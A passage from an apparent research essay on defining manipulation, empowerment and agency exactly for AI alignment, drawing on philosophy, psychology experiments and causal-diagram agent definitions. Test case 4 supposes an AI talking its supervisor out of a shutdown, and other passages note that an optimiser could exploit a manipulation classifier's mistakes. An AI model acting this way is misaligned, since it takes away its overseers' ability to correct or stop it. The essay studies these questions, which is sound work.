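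In 1945, Friedrich Waismann described how the rules for using a word can leave unforeseen cases undecided. Suppose an animal looks and behaves like a cat and then grows to a gigantic size. The rules for using "cat" do not settle whether it is still one, and adding a rule about size would leave other unforeseen cases possible. Waismann called this open texture and distinguished it from vagueness, which more accurate rules can fix. A mathematical definition avoids the problem within mathematics, but the problem returns when someone has to decide whether a real conversation fits the definition. This hardly matters in ordinary life, where such cases rarely arise, but a strong optimiser is likely to reach them. A designer can reduce the risk by keeping the AI to settings like those in which people have checked the definition, but this makes the AI less useful.

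W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that concepts such as art, democracy and social justice are essentially contested, meaning that using them properly inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper use. Empowerment seems to be another such concept. Two people may agree on all the facts about a worker who is free to resign but has no savings, and still disagree about whether she has power over her working life. Under Carnap's tolerance, researchers can define an exact quantity for each view and measure them all. That makes the dispute clearer, but anyone training a single AI still has to choose one, and the choice is partly political.

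Philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call concepts such as cruelty and courage thick because they describe and evaluate at once. Manipulation seems to be thick too, while influence is not. John McDowell doubted that one can always separate out the description, define it exactly and add the evaluation afterwards. The cases a thick word covers may have nothing in common apart from people's attitude to them, so an outsider who did not understand the attitude could not predict how people would apply the word to new cases. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith answered that people learn such words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, so there must be some pattern for them to learn. This is persuasive, but a pattern that a brain can learn may not fit into a short formula. A trained classifier might then recognise manipulation fairly well without anyone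 having a True Name for it, and an AI under enough optimisation pressure could find the classifier's mistakes.

Ian Hacking pointed out that people, unlike stones, can change in response to how others classify them. His best-known example is multiple personality. As the diagnosis became familiar from the 1970s, more patients showed the condition, and by his account the number of personalities per patient rose from two or three to an average of 17 within a decade. Critics such as Muhammad Ali Khalidi reply that classification can change other things as well. Breeders changed dogs by sorting them into types, and biologists still study dogs successfully. An exact definition of manipulation is therefore still possible despite this feedback, but one based on more general quantities might last longer than one based on a list of current sales tricks, which would soon be out of date.

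### A checklist

How strictly to apply these requirements depends on the use. A researcher comparing two shopping websites can manage with a measure that would fail under pressure, as long as neither company is trying to beat it. A designer who trains an AI on the same measure cannot. For that more demanding use, a definition of manipulation, empowerment or agency should meet the following requirements:

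1. Its author states which everyday use of the word it replaces, and gives clear cases that it should include and clear cases that it should exclude.
2. It agrees with ordinary judgement in nearly all of those cases, and each exception has a better justification than the convenience of the formula.
3. Two people who apply it to the same facts get the same answer. They must therefore also agree on any baseline, probabilities or list of options that the formula requires.
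4. It has at least one provable or testable relation to other concepts with exact definitions of their own.
5. It stays approximately right in the cases that a strong optimiser would find, including influence spread over many messages.
6. Someone can calculate it, or at least put a limit on its error, from what a designer could realistically know about a person.
7. Any judgement about what is good for people is explicit, and does not enter through an undefined word such as "legitimate" or "undue".
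8. It still works after people, companies and AIs have learned about it and adjusted their behaviour.
9. No simpler definition does the job equally well.

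## Recording what people mean by manipulation, empowerment and agency

Before replacing an everyday concept with an exact definition, researchers have to find out what people mean by it. Philosophers do this by proposing definitions and looking for counterexamples. Psychologists write short stories that differ in one detail and check whether that detail changes people's judgements.

### Four accounts of manipulation

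Manipulation is easy to recognise. Joel Rudinow, who published one of the first philosophical papers on it in 1978, reported that everyone he met knew at once what he had in mind and could give examples. But the examples vary widely. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) describes an ordinary morning that includes an alarm clock set ten minutes fast, toothpaste whitened only to suggest cleanliness, and a parent who tells a small daughter that dressing quickly will prove she is a grown-up.

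The most popular account of manipulation, that it bypasses or subverts the other person's reason, doesn't always match how people use the word. The account does fit an advertiser who shows a dull product next to an exciting picture, which bypasses reason, and a salesman who presents a correlation as a cause, which subverts it. But a candidate who dresses smartly for a job interview also influences the interviewers without giving them reasons, and people don't normally call that manipulation. Someone can also manipulate a person whose reason is working normally. The philosopher Moti Gorin imagines Jacques, who believes that without God he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James has manipulated him without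 bypassing or subverting his reason.

James's fault seems to lie in his attitude to the reasons he gives. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator is interested in reasons as causal levers, and not as justifications. Gorin turned a similar idea into a definition. A manipulates B if A deliberately and without coercion influences B to do something, and one of four conditions holds:

- A believes that B lacks sufficient reason to do it.
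- A believes that B has sufficient reason, but this is not what motivates A.
- B's reason does motivate A, but A deliberately leads B to act for some other reason.
- A uses a means of influence, such as background music, that does not reliably track reasons.

Cohen tests Gorin's conditions with the example of David, who hopes to meet a friend of Dina's at a party. Dina asks David whether she should go. He truthfully tells her about the useful people she would meet there, hoping that she will bring her friend. Despite his ulterior motive, he has answered her question with good advice, and Cohen does not think he has manipulated her. In a second version, David knows that Dina is attracted to him and offers the same advice without being asked. Cohen counts this as manipulation, but Gorin's conditions don't explain why it should matter who began the conversation.

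A manipulator can also care about the other person's reasons. Michael wants Rachel to take a master's degree because it would be good for her. He knows that she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his own plan to take one and recommends it in a flat voice. Cohen calls this manipulative. Some people might call it tact, and Cohen expects readers to disagree about some of the examples.

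Robert Noggle's account concerns the effect on the victim. He thinks that a manipulator tries to trick someone into a mistaken state of mind, which may be a false belief, an emotion that does not fit the situation, or attention to the wrong thing. This account has the advantage of not counting emotional appeals as manipulation when they help people appreciate the facts. Cohen gives a counterexample in which Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D over option A, but Gabby is indifferent between them. Daphne persuades her to choose B, then C, then D, with sound arguments at each step. Gabby never makes a mistake, though Daphne has been steering her throughout. Some tricks also hardly seem manipulative. A grumpy man called Smith tells a passer-by that he doesn't know the way to the market, because he wants to avoid a conversation. The passer-by now has a false belief, but Smith has no plan for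 him.

Other philosophers, including Marcia Baron, compare manipulation with coercion and describe it as pressure that is easier to resist. But someone who mentions her preferred option first, because she knows that the order affects choices, puts no pressure on anyone. Even when there is pressure, its strength doesn't determine whether it is coercive. Suppose a gang member threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, while a rich man who enjoys toying with people offers you a million dollars for them. The offer may be much harder to refuse, but only the threat is normally considered coercive. Noggle has tried to treat pressure as a kind of trickery, on the grounds that it makes people give in against their better judgement. Anne Barnhill's example of a family holiday is a problem for this view, because the person who gives in judges correctly. One parent doesn't want to go camping,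 so the other calls out to the children to ask who does. They cheer, and it is now better for the reluctant parent to go than to disappoint them.

Cohen argues that in each case people need some sense of which influences are manipulative before they can apply the definition correctly. This raises the suspicion that no definition will capture manipulation. Cohen then treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which people apply by recognising a set of overlapping features rather than by checking for a feature that every case shares.

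The counterexamples make a perfect definition look unlikely, but Carnap did not require a perfect match with ordinary use. Some mismatches would also do little harm. A designer could accept a definition that counted Smith's lie as manipulation, since users would lose nothing if an AI never lied to brush them off. But a definition that did not count what James did as manipulation would be dangerous, because a capable AI could do the same using only good arguments.

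### An uncaused will

*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* offers a psychological explanation of why people find these concepts natural. It starts from vitalistic force, the inherent unpredictability that people project onto animals and one another. Byrnes points out that this impression does not match how unpredictable a thing actually is. A Geiger counter feels like a mere mechanism even though its clicks are unpredictable, while Homer Simpson seems alive even in a repeated episode, where he is completely predictable.

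The next step produces the idea of wanting. Someone watching a man drink coffee can't predict exactly how his hand will move, but she can predict that the coffee will reach his mouth. When people can predict the result of someone's actions but not the details, they say that he wants the result.

People also notice that their own thoughts and actions are hard to predict in detail but tend towards certain ends, so they infer that something inside them wants those ends. Byrnes calls this the Active Self. Intuitively, nothing causes its choices, so explaining a choice seems to make it less free. For example, a person who learns that she wants food because her empty stomach has released a hormone called ghrelin may feel slightly like a puppet.

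Finally, people use this picture to decide whose action something was. Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. The chain of causes seems to begin with Bob's will, so people say that Bob manipulated Ahmed. If someone tricks or brainwashes another person into robbing a bank, people likewise hold the one who wanted the robbery responsible. On Byrnes's account, empowerment and agency also depend on this picture, since both mean roughly that a person's own uncaused will is fulfilled.

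This explains some counterexamples to the philosophical definitions. Jacques and Gabby both reason well, but the events in each story begin with what somebody else wanted. However, a definition that only traced causes back to someone's will would be too broad. A chemistry teacher may want a pupil to become a chemist, and succeed through years of good lessons. The pupil's career then traces back to the teacher's will, but few people would call this manipulation.

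### Approval and disapproval

Byrnes's second ingredient would separate the teacher from James. He thinks the choice between "counsel" and "manipulation" depends partly on whether the speaker approves, since people tend to call an interaction counsel if it seems good and manipulation if it seems bad. People who learn to influence others usually choose the flattering word for themselves, which is why there is a book called *How to Win Friends and Influence People* and not one called *How to Manipulate People into Liking You*. He believes this fits the story about free will, because people tend to see a motive they are happy with as part of their own will and an unwelcome one as an urge that undermines it. He adds that the judgement should ideally be made before the interaction, since a successfully brainwashed person will be glad of it afterwards.

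Approval cannot be the whole difference, because people sometimes approve of an act and still call it manipulation. Cohen mentions doctors who manipulate patients into accepting important treatment, and argues later in the book that manipulation is not inherently bad.

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that people tell manipulation from counsel by who benefits. On this view, persuasion is counsel if it is for the listener's own good, even if the speaker also gains, and manipulation if it helps the speaker and harms the listener. This covers many ordinary cases, but it counts Michael's treatment of Rachel as counsel, along with every other manipulation for someone's own good. Another commenter proposed consent as the difference, since people who agree to be influenced call it therapy or coaching. A third replied that plenty of people who consented to therapy or coaching later felt manipulated.

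### Describing deception without free will

Another commenter objected that Byrnes relies too heavily on free will, arguing that deception needs only beliefs and preferences. Suppose two people, A and H, each prefer some outcomes to others. A tells H falsehoods or half-truths that predictably give H false beliefs, and H acts on those beliefs in a way that furthers A's preferences. Everything in this description has a cause, so even if people usually think of deception in terms of free will, an exact definition could leave it out.

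Byrnes replied that a particular example may not mention free will, but that a lifetime of thinking in terms of free will gives words like "manipulation" associations that fit that idea. He added that he had meant the psychological account only to make readers take seriously the possibility that manipulation has no exact definition, not to prove it. He is almost certain that someone could in principle define a sock exactly, though he doesn't know how, because the everyday notion plainly refers to something real. He does not think this is obvious for manipulation.

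The objection seems right about lies, but it less clearly applies to influence without falsehood. In the commenter's description, the false belief distinguishes A's conduct from ordinary conversation. If A instead tells H only true and relevant things, and H ends up wanting what A wants, H's action furthers both A's preferences and H's new ones. To say that something has gone wrong, one has to give H's earlier preferences special standing or object to how they changed. The commenter's example doesn't show how to do either.

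### How manipulation changes judgements of responsibility

Psychologists have tested something close to the central step in Byrnes's account, that a person seems less free when somebody else's will lies behind what he does. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, ran seven online experiments, each with 480 participants in the United States. Each participant read one version of one of six stories. In each story, one person, animal or thing sets off a chain of events that leads another to cause someone's death.

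In one of the stories, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug in it makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, and he deliberately knocks a table into a man called Cedric, as the tourist had planned. In the comparison version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman deliberately knocks the table over to kill Cedric because he would rather kill someone than be scalded. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each party was morally responsible, exercised free will, deserved blame and caused the death. Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four answers into one score.

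The first experiment compared the full manipulator with the pigeon and its counterparts in the other stories. The other six experiments added one feature at a time to find out which features mattered. The scores below are for the second person, averaged over all six stories.

| What the first party's side of the story adds | Second person's score with it | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| A full manipulator instead of an animal or thing | 3.52 | 5.74 |
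| Being human | 2.75 | 2.77 |
| Acting on purpose | 3.63 | 3.96 |
| Foreseeing the second person's action | 4.20 | 3.92 |
| Intending the second person's action | 5.47 | 5.83 |
| Intending the death as well | 4.87 | 5.44 |
| Bypassing the second person's normal deliberation | 3.63 | 5.42 |

(In the experiments on being human, acting on purpose and foresight, the second person did not intend the death, so his scores are lower for that reason.)

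Whether the first agent was human, acted on purpose or foresaw the second person's action made no statistically significant difference to the second person's score. The score was slightly lower when the first agent intended that action, and also when the first agent intended the death. Bypassing the second person's deliberation, for example with drugs or subliminal signals, lowered it greatly. Among second people who intended the death, only those whose deliberation had been bypassed had average scores below the scale's midpoint of 4.

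In the first experiment, manipulation lowered the second person's average rating for free will from 5.62 to 2.64, but his rating for causing the death fell only from 6.03 to 4.52. Participants still tended to agree that the drugged man caused the death, but to deny that he did so freely.

Murray and Lombrozo noticed that some of these effects might have nothing to do with manipulation. When the second person intended the death, participants also held the first person less responsible, although the second had no influence on what the first did. Two people who intend the same killing may seem to share the responsibility. The first party's part in the story affected the second person's score significantly more than the reverse only in the two experiments that added bypassing, so bypassing seems to be what distinguishes manipulation.

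The results give Byrnes some support, because in two studies it mattered whether somebody else's intention lay behind the act. In earlier work that Murray and Lombrozo describe, Feltz (2013) found that people excuse someone less when a brain tumour "manipulates" him than when another agent does. Phillips and Shaw (2015) told participants about workers who attack a village. Participants blamed the workers less if the government had intentionally manipulated them into the attack than if its influence was unintentional, or if the attack came about in a way the government had not planned.

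People don't seem to require a will without causes, however. The businessman's choice to murder had an obvious cause in the pigeon version, and participants still gave him 5.74. Murray and Nahmias argued in 2014 that most people think determinism threatens free will only when they confuse it with bypassing. Determinism is the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, but a person's deliberation can still be one of the causes of what she does. These experiments don't strictly test Byrnes's claim, because participants were told what provoked the businessman but were not given a step-by-step explanation of why he chose as he did. Byrnes expects that kind of explanation to make a choice feel less free.

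Murray and Lombrozo explain their results by how reliably an outcome depends on each person. Someone who intends an outcome will usually bring it about even if circumstances change. If a wall stands between Romeo and Juliet, he finds a way round it. Likewise, if the tourist is determined that Cedric should die, the death depends less on the particular businessman and more on the tourist. This explanation requires causes and intentions but no uncaused will, so it is a more promising starting point for an exact definition.

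The experiments provide less evidence about conversation. The version closest to persuasion is the one without bypassing in the last experiment, where the first person arranges the circumstances and the second reasons his own way to the killing. Participants rated the second person's responsibility at 5.42 and the first person's at 5.90, so they held both highly responsible. If people judge persuasion the same way, they will blame an AI that argues someone into a bad decision, but they will blame the person it persuaded almost as much.

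### What people mean by "intentionally"

Research on intentional action bears on the everyday concept of agency. In 1997, Malle and Knobe asked undergraduates what it means to do something intentionally. The answers contained five components: a desire for the outcome, a belief that the act will lead to it, an intention to act, the skill to perform the act, and awareness of what one is doing.

People's judgements do not always follow this list. In a story that Knobe published in 2003, the chairman of a company hears that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and approves the programme. People say he harmed the environment intentionally, though he had no desire to harm it. In another version, the programme will help the environment and the chairman is just as indifferent, but people deny that he helped it intentionally.

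Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of ‘intentionally’*, propose that a single idea underlies these judgements: someone did X intentionally to the extent that X causally depended on how much she wanted it to happen, or not to happen. The dependence also has to work in the usual way, through her beliefs and a decision.

In their first study, 195 participants read 19 sentences about a woman called Anne, such as "Anne was sweating" and "Anne stole a pound of peaches". One group rated how intentional each event was, and the other rated how much it depended on whether Anne wanted it to happen. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was 0.96, out of a maximum of 1.

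The second study had 201 participants. In its story, Alice is driving to a shop to buy a gun because she wants to kill a man she hates. In one version, she recognises him crossing the road and runs him over. In the other, she fails to brake in time and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the same man. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating of whether she killed him intentionally was 6.78 in the first version and 2.76 in the second. The average rating of whether her desire caused his death fell from 6.17 to 3.48. Without the desire she would not have been on that road, but it would rarely have led to his death in that way, and people seem to discount such causes.

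In a third study, with 66 participants, Quillien and German found that people can see an action as intentional even when the person doing it has very little belief that it will succeed. In one story, a skilled bowler thinks he has almost no chance of knocking over some pins because his friends have told him they are made of heavy metal. He tries as hard as he can and succeeds. Across the three stories, participants gave the characters an average of 2.24 out of 7 for believing that they would succeed and 4.64 for acting intentionally.

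Quillien and German then gave the chairman story to 198 people, who answered on a scale from 1 to 9. The average rating for acting intentionally was 7.26 when he harmed the environment and 3.06 when he helped it. The average rating for whether his not caring caused the outcome was 7.23 for the harm and 4.42 for the help. Quillien and German suggest that people compare him with a chairman who cares about the environment as much as he should. That chairman would have rejected the harmful programme but still approved the helpful one, so the real chairman's indifference changed the outcome only in the harmful case.

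If this is right, a judgement can depend on both moral standards and facts. People use the standard to choose which alternative to imagine, then use the facts to judge whether the outcome would have been different. They might judge manipulation in the same way, by comparing what an adviser did with what a decent adviser would have done and asking whether the listener would have decided differently. A definition based on this comparison would need a baseline that includes an explicit moral judgement.

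Quillien and German also imagine a king whose advisers read his wishes from a brain sensor. When they learn that he would like a bridge, they build it without asking him. The bridge exists because he wants it, but he did not build it intentionally, since he never decided to. An AI that was good enough at guessing people's wishes could put everyone in the king's position. They would get what they wanted, which is part of what people mean by empowerment, but fewer of the results would be their own doing.

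In the opposite case, the story says that the drugged businessman acts intentionally and does what he wants, but participants doubted that he exercised free will. The everyday concept of agency therefore seems to contain at least two conditions that usually occur together. What happens depends on a person's wants through her own decisions, and she came to have those wants in an acceptable way. This resembles the confusion between heat and temperature, and an exact account of agency might have to measure the two conditions separately.

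### Whether everyone has the same concepts

This assumes that there is one folk psychology to record. Nichols and Ulatowski suggested in 2007 that even the word "intentionally" has more than one meaning. People sometimes use it to mean that someone had a motive for what she did, and sometimes only that she knew it would happen. Quillien and German reply, in effect, that one concept can produce varied judgements if it is made of parts, such as causation, that work in complicated ways. Their results make that plausible, but a correlation between two groups' averages does not show that the individuals in those groups agreed with one another.

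Murray and Lombrozo also found that the second person's score differed significantly between their six stories in every experiment. When they tested whether it mattered that either party was human, the only significant difference was between stories.

Differences between cultures may be larger. Byrnes says the intuitions he describes are somewhat specific to mainstream Western culture, and cites Joseph Henrich's *The WEIRDest People in the World* (2020), which argues that people outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies tend to have rather different intuitions about free will and responsibility. He adds that advanced meditators can lose the sense of an Active Self altogether, though he thinks what replaces it is usually just as mistaken. He admits that he struggles to understand the non-Western views and invites correction.

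Murray and Lombrozo's results can't settle this because all their participants were in the United States. A definition of manipulation that fits American judgements might not fit what people elsewhere object to, so its author should say whose usage it is meant to capture. If people in different cultures share a practical sense of what depends on what but explain free will differently, a definition based on causal dependence would probably work better across cultures than one based on an inner self. This is a guess, which researchers could test by giving the same stories to people in several countries.

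### Six test cases

These six cases, some clear and some difficult, come from the discussion of Byrnes's post, a few of them slightly adapted.

1. Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. This is manipulation, and any definition that misses it is too narrow.
2. An AI tells a woman that the shop she is going to is closed, which is true, and she changes her plans. This is not manipulation. It changes what she does next, but not what she wants for its own sake.
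3. An AI tells a listener intense, true stories about the suffering of pigs, and afterwards she cares more about pigs than she did before. People will disagree about this one. The alignment researcher Max Harms, who contrasted it with the closed shop, thinks that an AI should not do it, unless the stories counteract some other pressure on her. Someone who accepts Noggle's account could reply that they may help her to appreciate the facts.
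4. An AI talks its supervisor out of shutting it down. Byrnes thinks people would see this as undermining the supervisor's free will, and it is certainly not what they want from a corrigible AI. The verdict is less secure if everything the AI says is true and the shutdown would have been a mistake.
5. An AI tutor works hard to make an unwelcome truth understood, and tries one explanation after another until the student sees it. This is counsel, even though the tutor is deliberately trying to change what the student believes, and her desires may change as a result.
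6. Someone brainwashes a person into wanting paperclips above everything else, and she pursues them cleverly. This is manipulation, although she now acts intentionally, may be very good at getting what she wants, and would say that she is glad of the change.

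## Defining agency

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets cold, as though it wanted the room to be warm. A rock rolling down a hill reaches the bottom just as reliably, but hardly anyone would say it wanted to get there. An exact definition of agency has to explain this difference and also cover people.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what an object will do. An observer who takes the physical stance reasons from the object's material and the forces on it. If she takes the design stance, she assumes it will do what its makers built it to do. If she takes the intentional stance, she treats it "as if it were a rational agent" whose beliefs and desires govern its choices. For Dennett, an agent is roughly anything we can usefully treat this way.

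Much depends on the word "useful". We can say that a rock wants to reach the bottom of the hill, but this adds nothing to the explanation from gravity. In *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, McGregor and Chrisley (2020) try to specify when explanations by belief and goal are useful. They imagine an "ultra-scientist" who understands physics but has no concept of a mind. In her experiment, a ball rolls down a rugged surface and drops out of one of two chutes, 10 cm apart, always within five seconds. A small blob starts from the same place on the floor each time, and in over 90 per cent of trials it is under the correct chute within five seconds. She knows the blob's top speed, but she has never seen its path and does not know how it works.

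She can still predict roughly where the blob will be after three seconds. Suppose its top speed is 2 cm per second. With two seconds left, it must be within 4 cm of the chute the ball will come out of. The line halfway between the chutes is 5 cm from each, so the blob must already be on that chute's side. She has inferred an earlier event from a later one, as people do when they predict someone's actions from that person's goal.

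The ultra-scientist needs the concept of belief when she knows what can and can't affect the blob. Suppose a door diverts the ball to the other chute, and nothing about the door can affect the blob in time. She should then expect the blob to go where the ball would have come out without the door. This imagined world, in which the ball takes its usual route, serves as a false belief. McGregor and Chrisley therefore argue that the concepts of belief and goal are useful to an observer who knows more about where a system's behaviour leads than about its mechanism, and who also knows which facts can affect the system.

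This explains when the intentional stance is useful, but not why it should remain useful in new circumstances. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised this problem in a discussion of jbkjr's essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021). People worry that an AI will pursue a bad goal in situations unlike any they have observed. If calling it an agent only means that attributing goals to it has predicted its behaviour well so far, the label gives no reason to expect the same in those situations. In a reply that Shah agreed with, jbkjr said that one could require the predictions to hold in new situations too, but conceded that this would take further assumptions about what produces the behaviour.

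In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues turned the intentional stance into a measure that counts a system as an agent to the extent that naming an objective shortens the description of its behaviour. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues point out two faults in this measure in *Discovering Agents* (2022). First, if a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, its behaviour can already be described in one bit, and naming a goal cannot shorten that. Second, the measure could classify a rock as an agent if the rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, because the measure takes into account only what a system actually does, and the rock behaves perfectly for the objective of stopping the water.

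### Predictable results from unpredictable actions

Another approach starts from what an observer cannot predict. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what he can expect when the chess champion Garry Kasparov, whose moves he cannot predict, plays an ordinary grandmaster. His best guess at either player's next move is whatever move looks best to Yudkowsky himself. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore affects only his prediction of the result, and he gives a high probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won.

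His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a strange city. He can't say which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he is confident of arriving, and he doesn't even need to know where they started. The contrast can be put in bits. If there are ten junctions, with three equally likely choices at each, the passenger's uncertainty about the route is

H(route) = 10 × log₂ 3 ≈ 15.8 bits.

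If he is 99 per cent sure that they will reach the airport, his uncertainty about the result is only about 0.08 bits.

Abram Demski calls the property behind such cases Vingean agency, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to predict someone smarter than oneself. In an example from *Vingean Agency* (2022), Bob thinks Alice knows everything he knows and more. He can't predict her actions, but he can expect them to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he could think of. He has little need for a separate account of her beliefs. If she wants cheese and turns left, he concludes that there is probably cheese on the left.

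This matches the everyday impression of wanting, which Byrnes also explains by predictable results and unpredictable details. But it fits an expert better than someone who has made a mistake. When Ahmed presses the button that Bob lied about, the important fact is that Ahmed's belief is false, and an observer who always trusts the agent's knowledge over her own can't represent that.

A predictable result and an unpredictable route are also not enough for agency. One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole. Others replied that, given the chance of each bounce going left or right, one can calculate that the ball reaches the bottom. Yudkowsky could not predict that Kasparov wins from his own probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves, and has to know what Kasparov is trying to do. Another reader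 pointed out that, unlike a chess player who gives up a piece to win the game, water does not flow uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later.

These replies deal with pinball but not with thermostats. A third reader observed that someone who sets a thermostat to 20 °C can predict the room's temperature indefinitely without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and the number of people in the room. All control systems work like this, and the reader saw nothing mysterious in it. A supporter of Vingean agency can accept the thermostat as a very simple agent, or at least as one for somebody who doesn't know how it works. Similarly, Demski says that ants have very little Vingean agency for him because he understands how they find the food in his house, but he usually finds it easier to think that they simply find it.

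Yudkowsky has also proposed a number for how strongly a process steers. *Measuring Optimization Power* starts by ranking all the possible outcomes by how well they fit the process's preferences. One then takes the proportion of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. If this proportion is f, the optimisation power is

log₂ (1/f).

Hitting a one-in-a-million target therefore takes about 20 bits. Demski suggests that this is arguably a formal version of Vingean agency.

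The number of bits depends on what would have happened otherwise. The general set-up in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes this explicit by including a default distribution, which gives the probabilities of the outcomes if nobody acts or if someone takes a default action. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room within one degree of 20 °C. If the unheated room could be at any temperature from 4 to 36 °C with equal probability, the thermostat has narrowed a 32-degree range to 2 degrees, which is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. On a mild day, when the range would be 18 to 22 °C, the same result counts as only 1 bit.

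A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* argued that because a program can now play provably correct draughts, its play is as automatic as water running downhill and seems to need no optimisation. This doesn't change the number of bits, which depends on the outcome and not on how the program reached it. But it suggests that the number leaves out part of what people find impressive about agents.

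### Movement towards a target

Alex Flint's *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that reliably ends up in a small set of target states T from anywhere in a much larger set B that contains T, even if something disturbs it on the way. This definition does not refer to an observer's ignorance. A marble in a bowl qualifies because it settles at the bottom wherever one releases it, and returns there after a push.

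One advantage of Flint's definition is that an observer can check whether a system meets it by disturbing the system and watching what happens, without knowing what the system believes. Another is that it covers cases where the goal-seeking is spread over several parts, such as a team building a house. Demski places the definition at the opposite end of a spectrum from Vingean agency, because Flint's observer can know everything about the system and predict its whole path.

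However, the marble seems no more an agent than the rock. The definition also applies to the whole optimising system, which for the house includes the builders, the bricks and the ground. Kenton and colleagues object that this leaves open which part is the agent and which is its environment. Flint proposed a further property, redirectability, which roughly means that changing the agent can change the target. Kenton and colleagues reply that changing almost any part of a system changes where it ends up. For example, moving the bowl redirects the marble.

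### Causal diagrams and the mouse

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A company that sets its prices to make a profit is an agent because it would set them differently if it learned that its customers cared more about price. A rock in a pipe is not an agent because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

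The exact definition uses causal diagrams. Each quantity is a point on the diagram, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first quantity directly affects the second, so deliberately setting the first (an intervention) can change the second. A barometer falls before a storm, but moving its needle by hand doesn't cause one, so there is no arrow from the barometer to the storm. Air pressure affects both, so it has an arrow to each.

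Their simplest example has a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its final position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's payoff (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. The diagram is

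D → X → U.

If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese by moving as intended when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

P(cheese | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

Choosing left gives it the remaining 0.30. The advantage of right over left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so right is better when p and q are both above a half or both below it. The best choice can therefore change when someone alters the ice or moves the cheese.

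| p (moves as it chose) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

In the third row, the ice usually carries the mouse the wrong way, so the mouse does best to aim away from the cheese. The mouse must be able to learn about such changes, for example through many trials under the new conditions.

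Kenton and colleagues then add a second layer to the diagram. Each original point gets a "mechanism", which fixes how it depends on the points before it. The mechanism for X is p, the mechanism for U is q, and the mechanism for D is the mouse's decision rule. Experiments show that changing p or q changes the decision rule, so an arrow runs from each to that rule. These arrows run from later stages to an earlier one because the mouse chooses based on what its choice will lead to.

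Another experiment shows what the mouse wants for its own sake. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the mouse gets cheese, regardless of where it ends up. A mouse that wants cheese will then stop adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. Its response to changes in the payoff, however, does not depend on what the payoff leads to. The procedure therefore labels D a decision and U the goal. This makes the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals exact and testable from the mouse's behaviour alone.

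Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether one includes the process that created it. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat works as before, so it is not an agent by itself. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The training process adapts, but the policy it produces generally doesn't once training has stopped. They regard this distinction as an insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

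Their analysis of a recommender system bears more directly on manipulation. An earlier proposal rewarded such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, not for real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change her opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether this works depends on where the model came from. If developers fitted it to past users' behaviour, a change in how people react to content would change the predicted clicks, and therefore the recommendations. The system would be adapting to the way its content changes opinions, which they treat as the sign of goal-directed influence. This result is substantial because the problem was not visible in the original diagram.

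The procedure finds the right diagram only if agents choose the best available action in every situation and the experimenter can change every mechanism and make the agents aware of the change. Nobody could do this to a person's whole life, though one can often run the experiment in imagination. The procedure also fails when two agents share a goal. Kenton and colleagues consider a robot that tries to satisfy a human's preferences without knowing them in advance, and find that the procedure assigns all the decisions to a single agent. They hope that a later version will separate the human from the robot. This failure matters for measuring human agency because many alignment researchers want to build AI that shares its user's goals.

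### Dependence on a frame of reference

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which quantities the diagram includes. Their example has three quantities: a blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer's reading is correct. When the diagram includes all three, drawing the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. If the diagram omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it instead omits whether the reading is correct, the blueprint is still the decision, but the thermometer becomes the goal.

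Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalise this in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a prior choice, and call the four choices together a reference frame.

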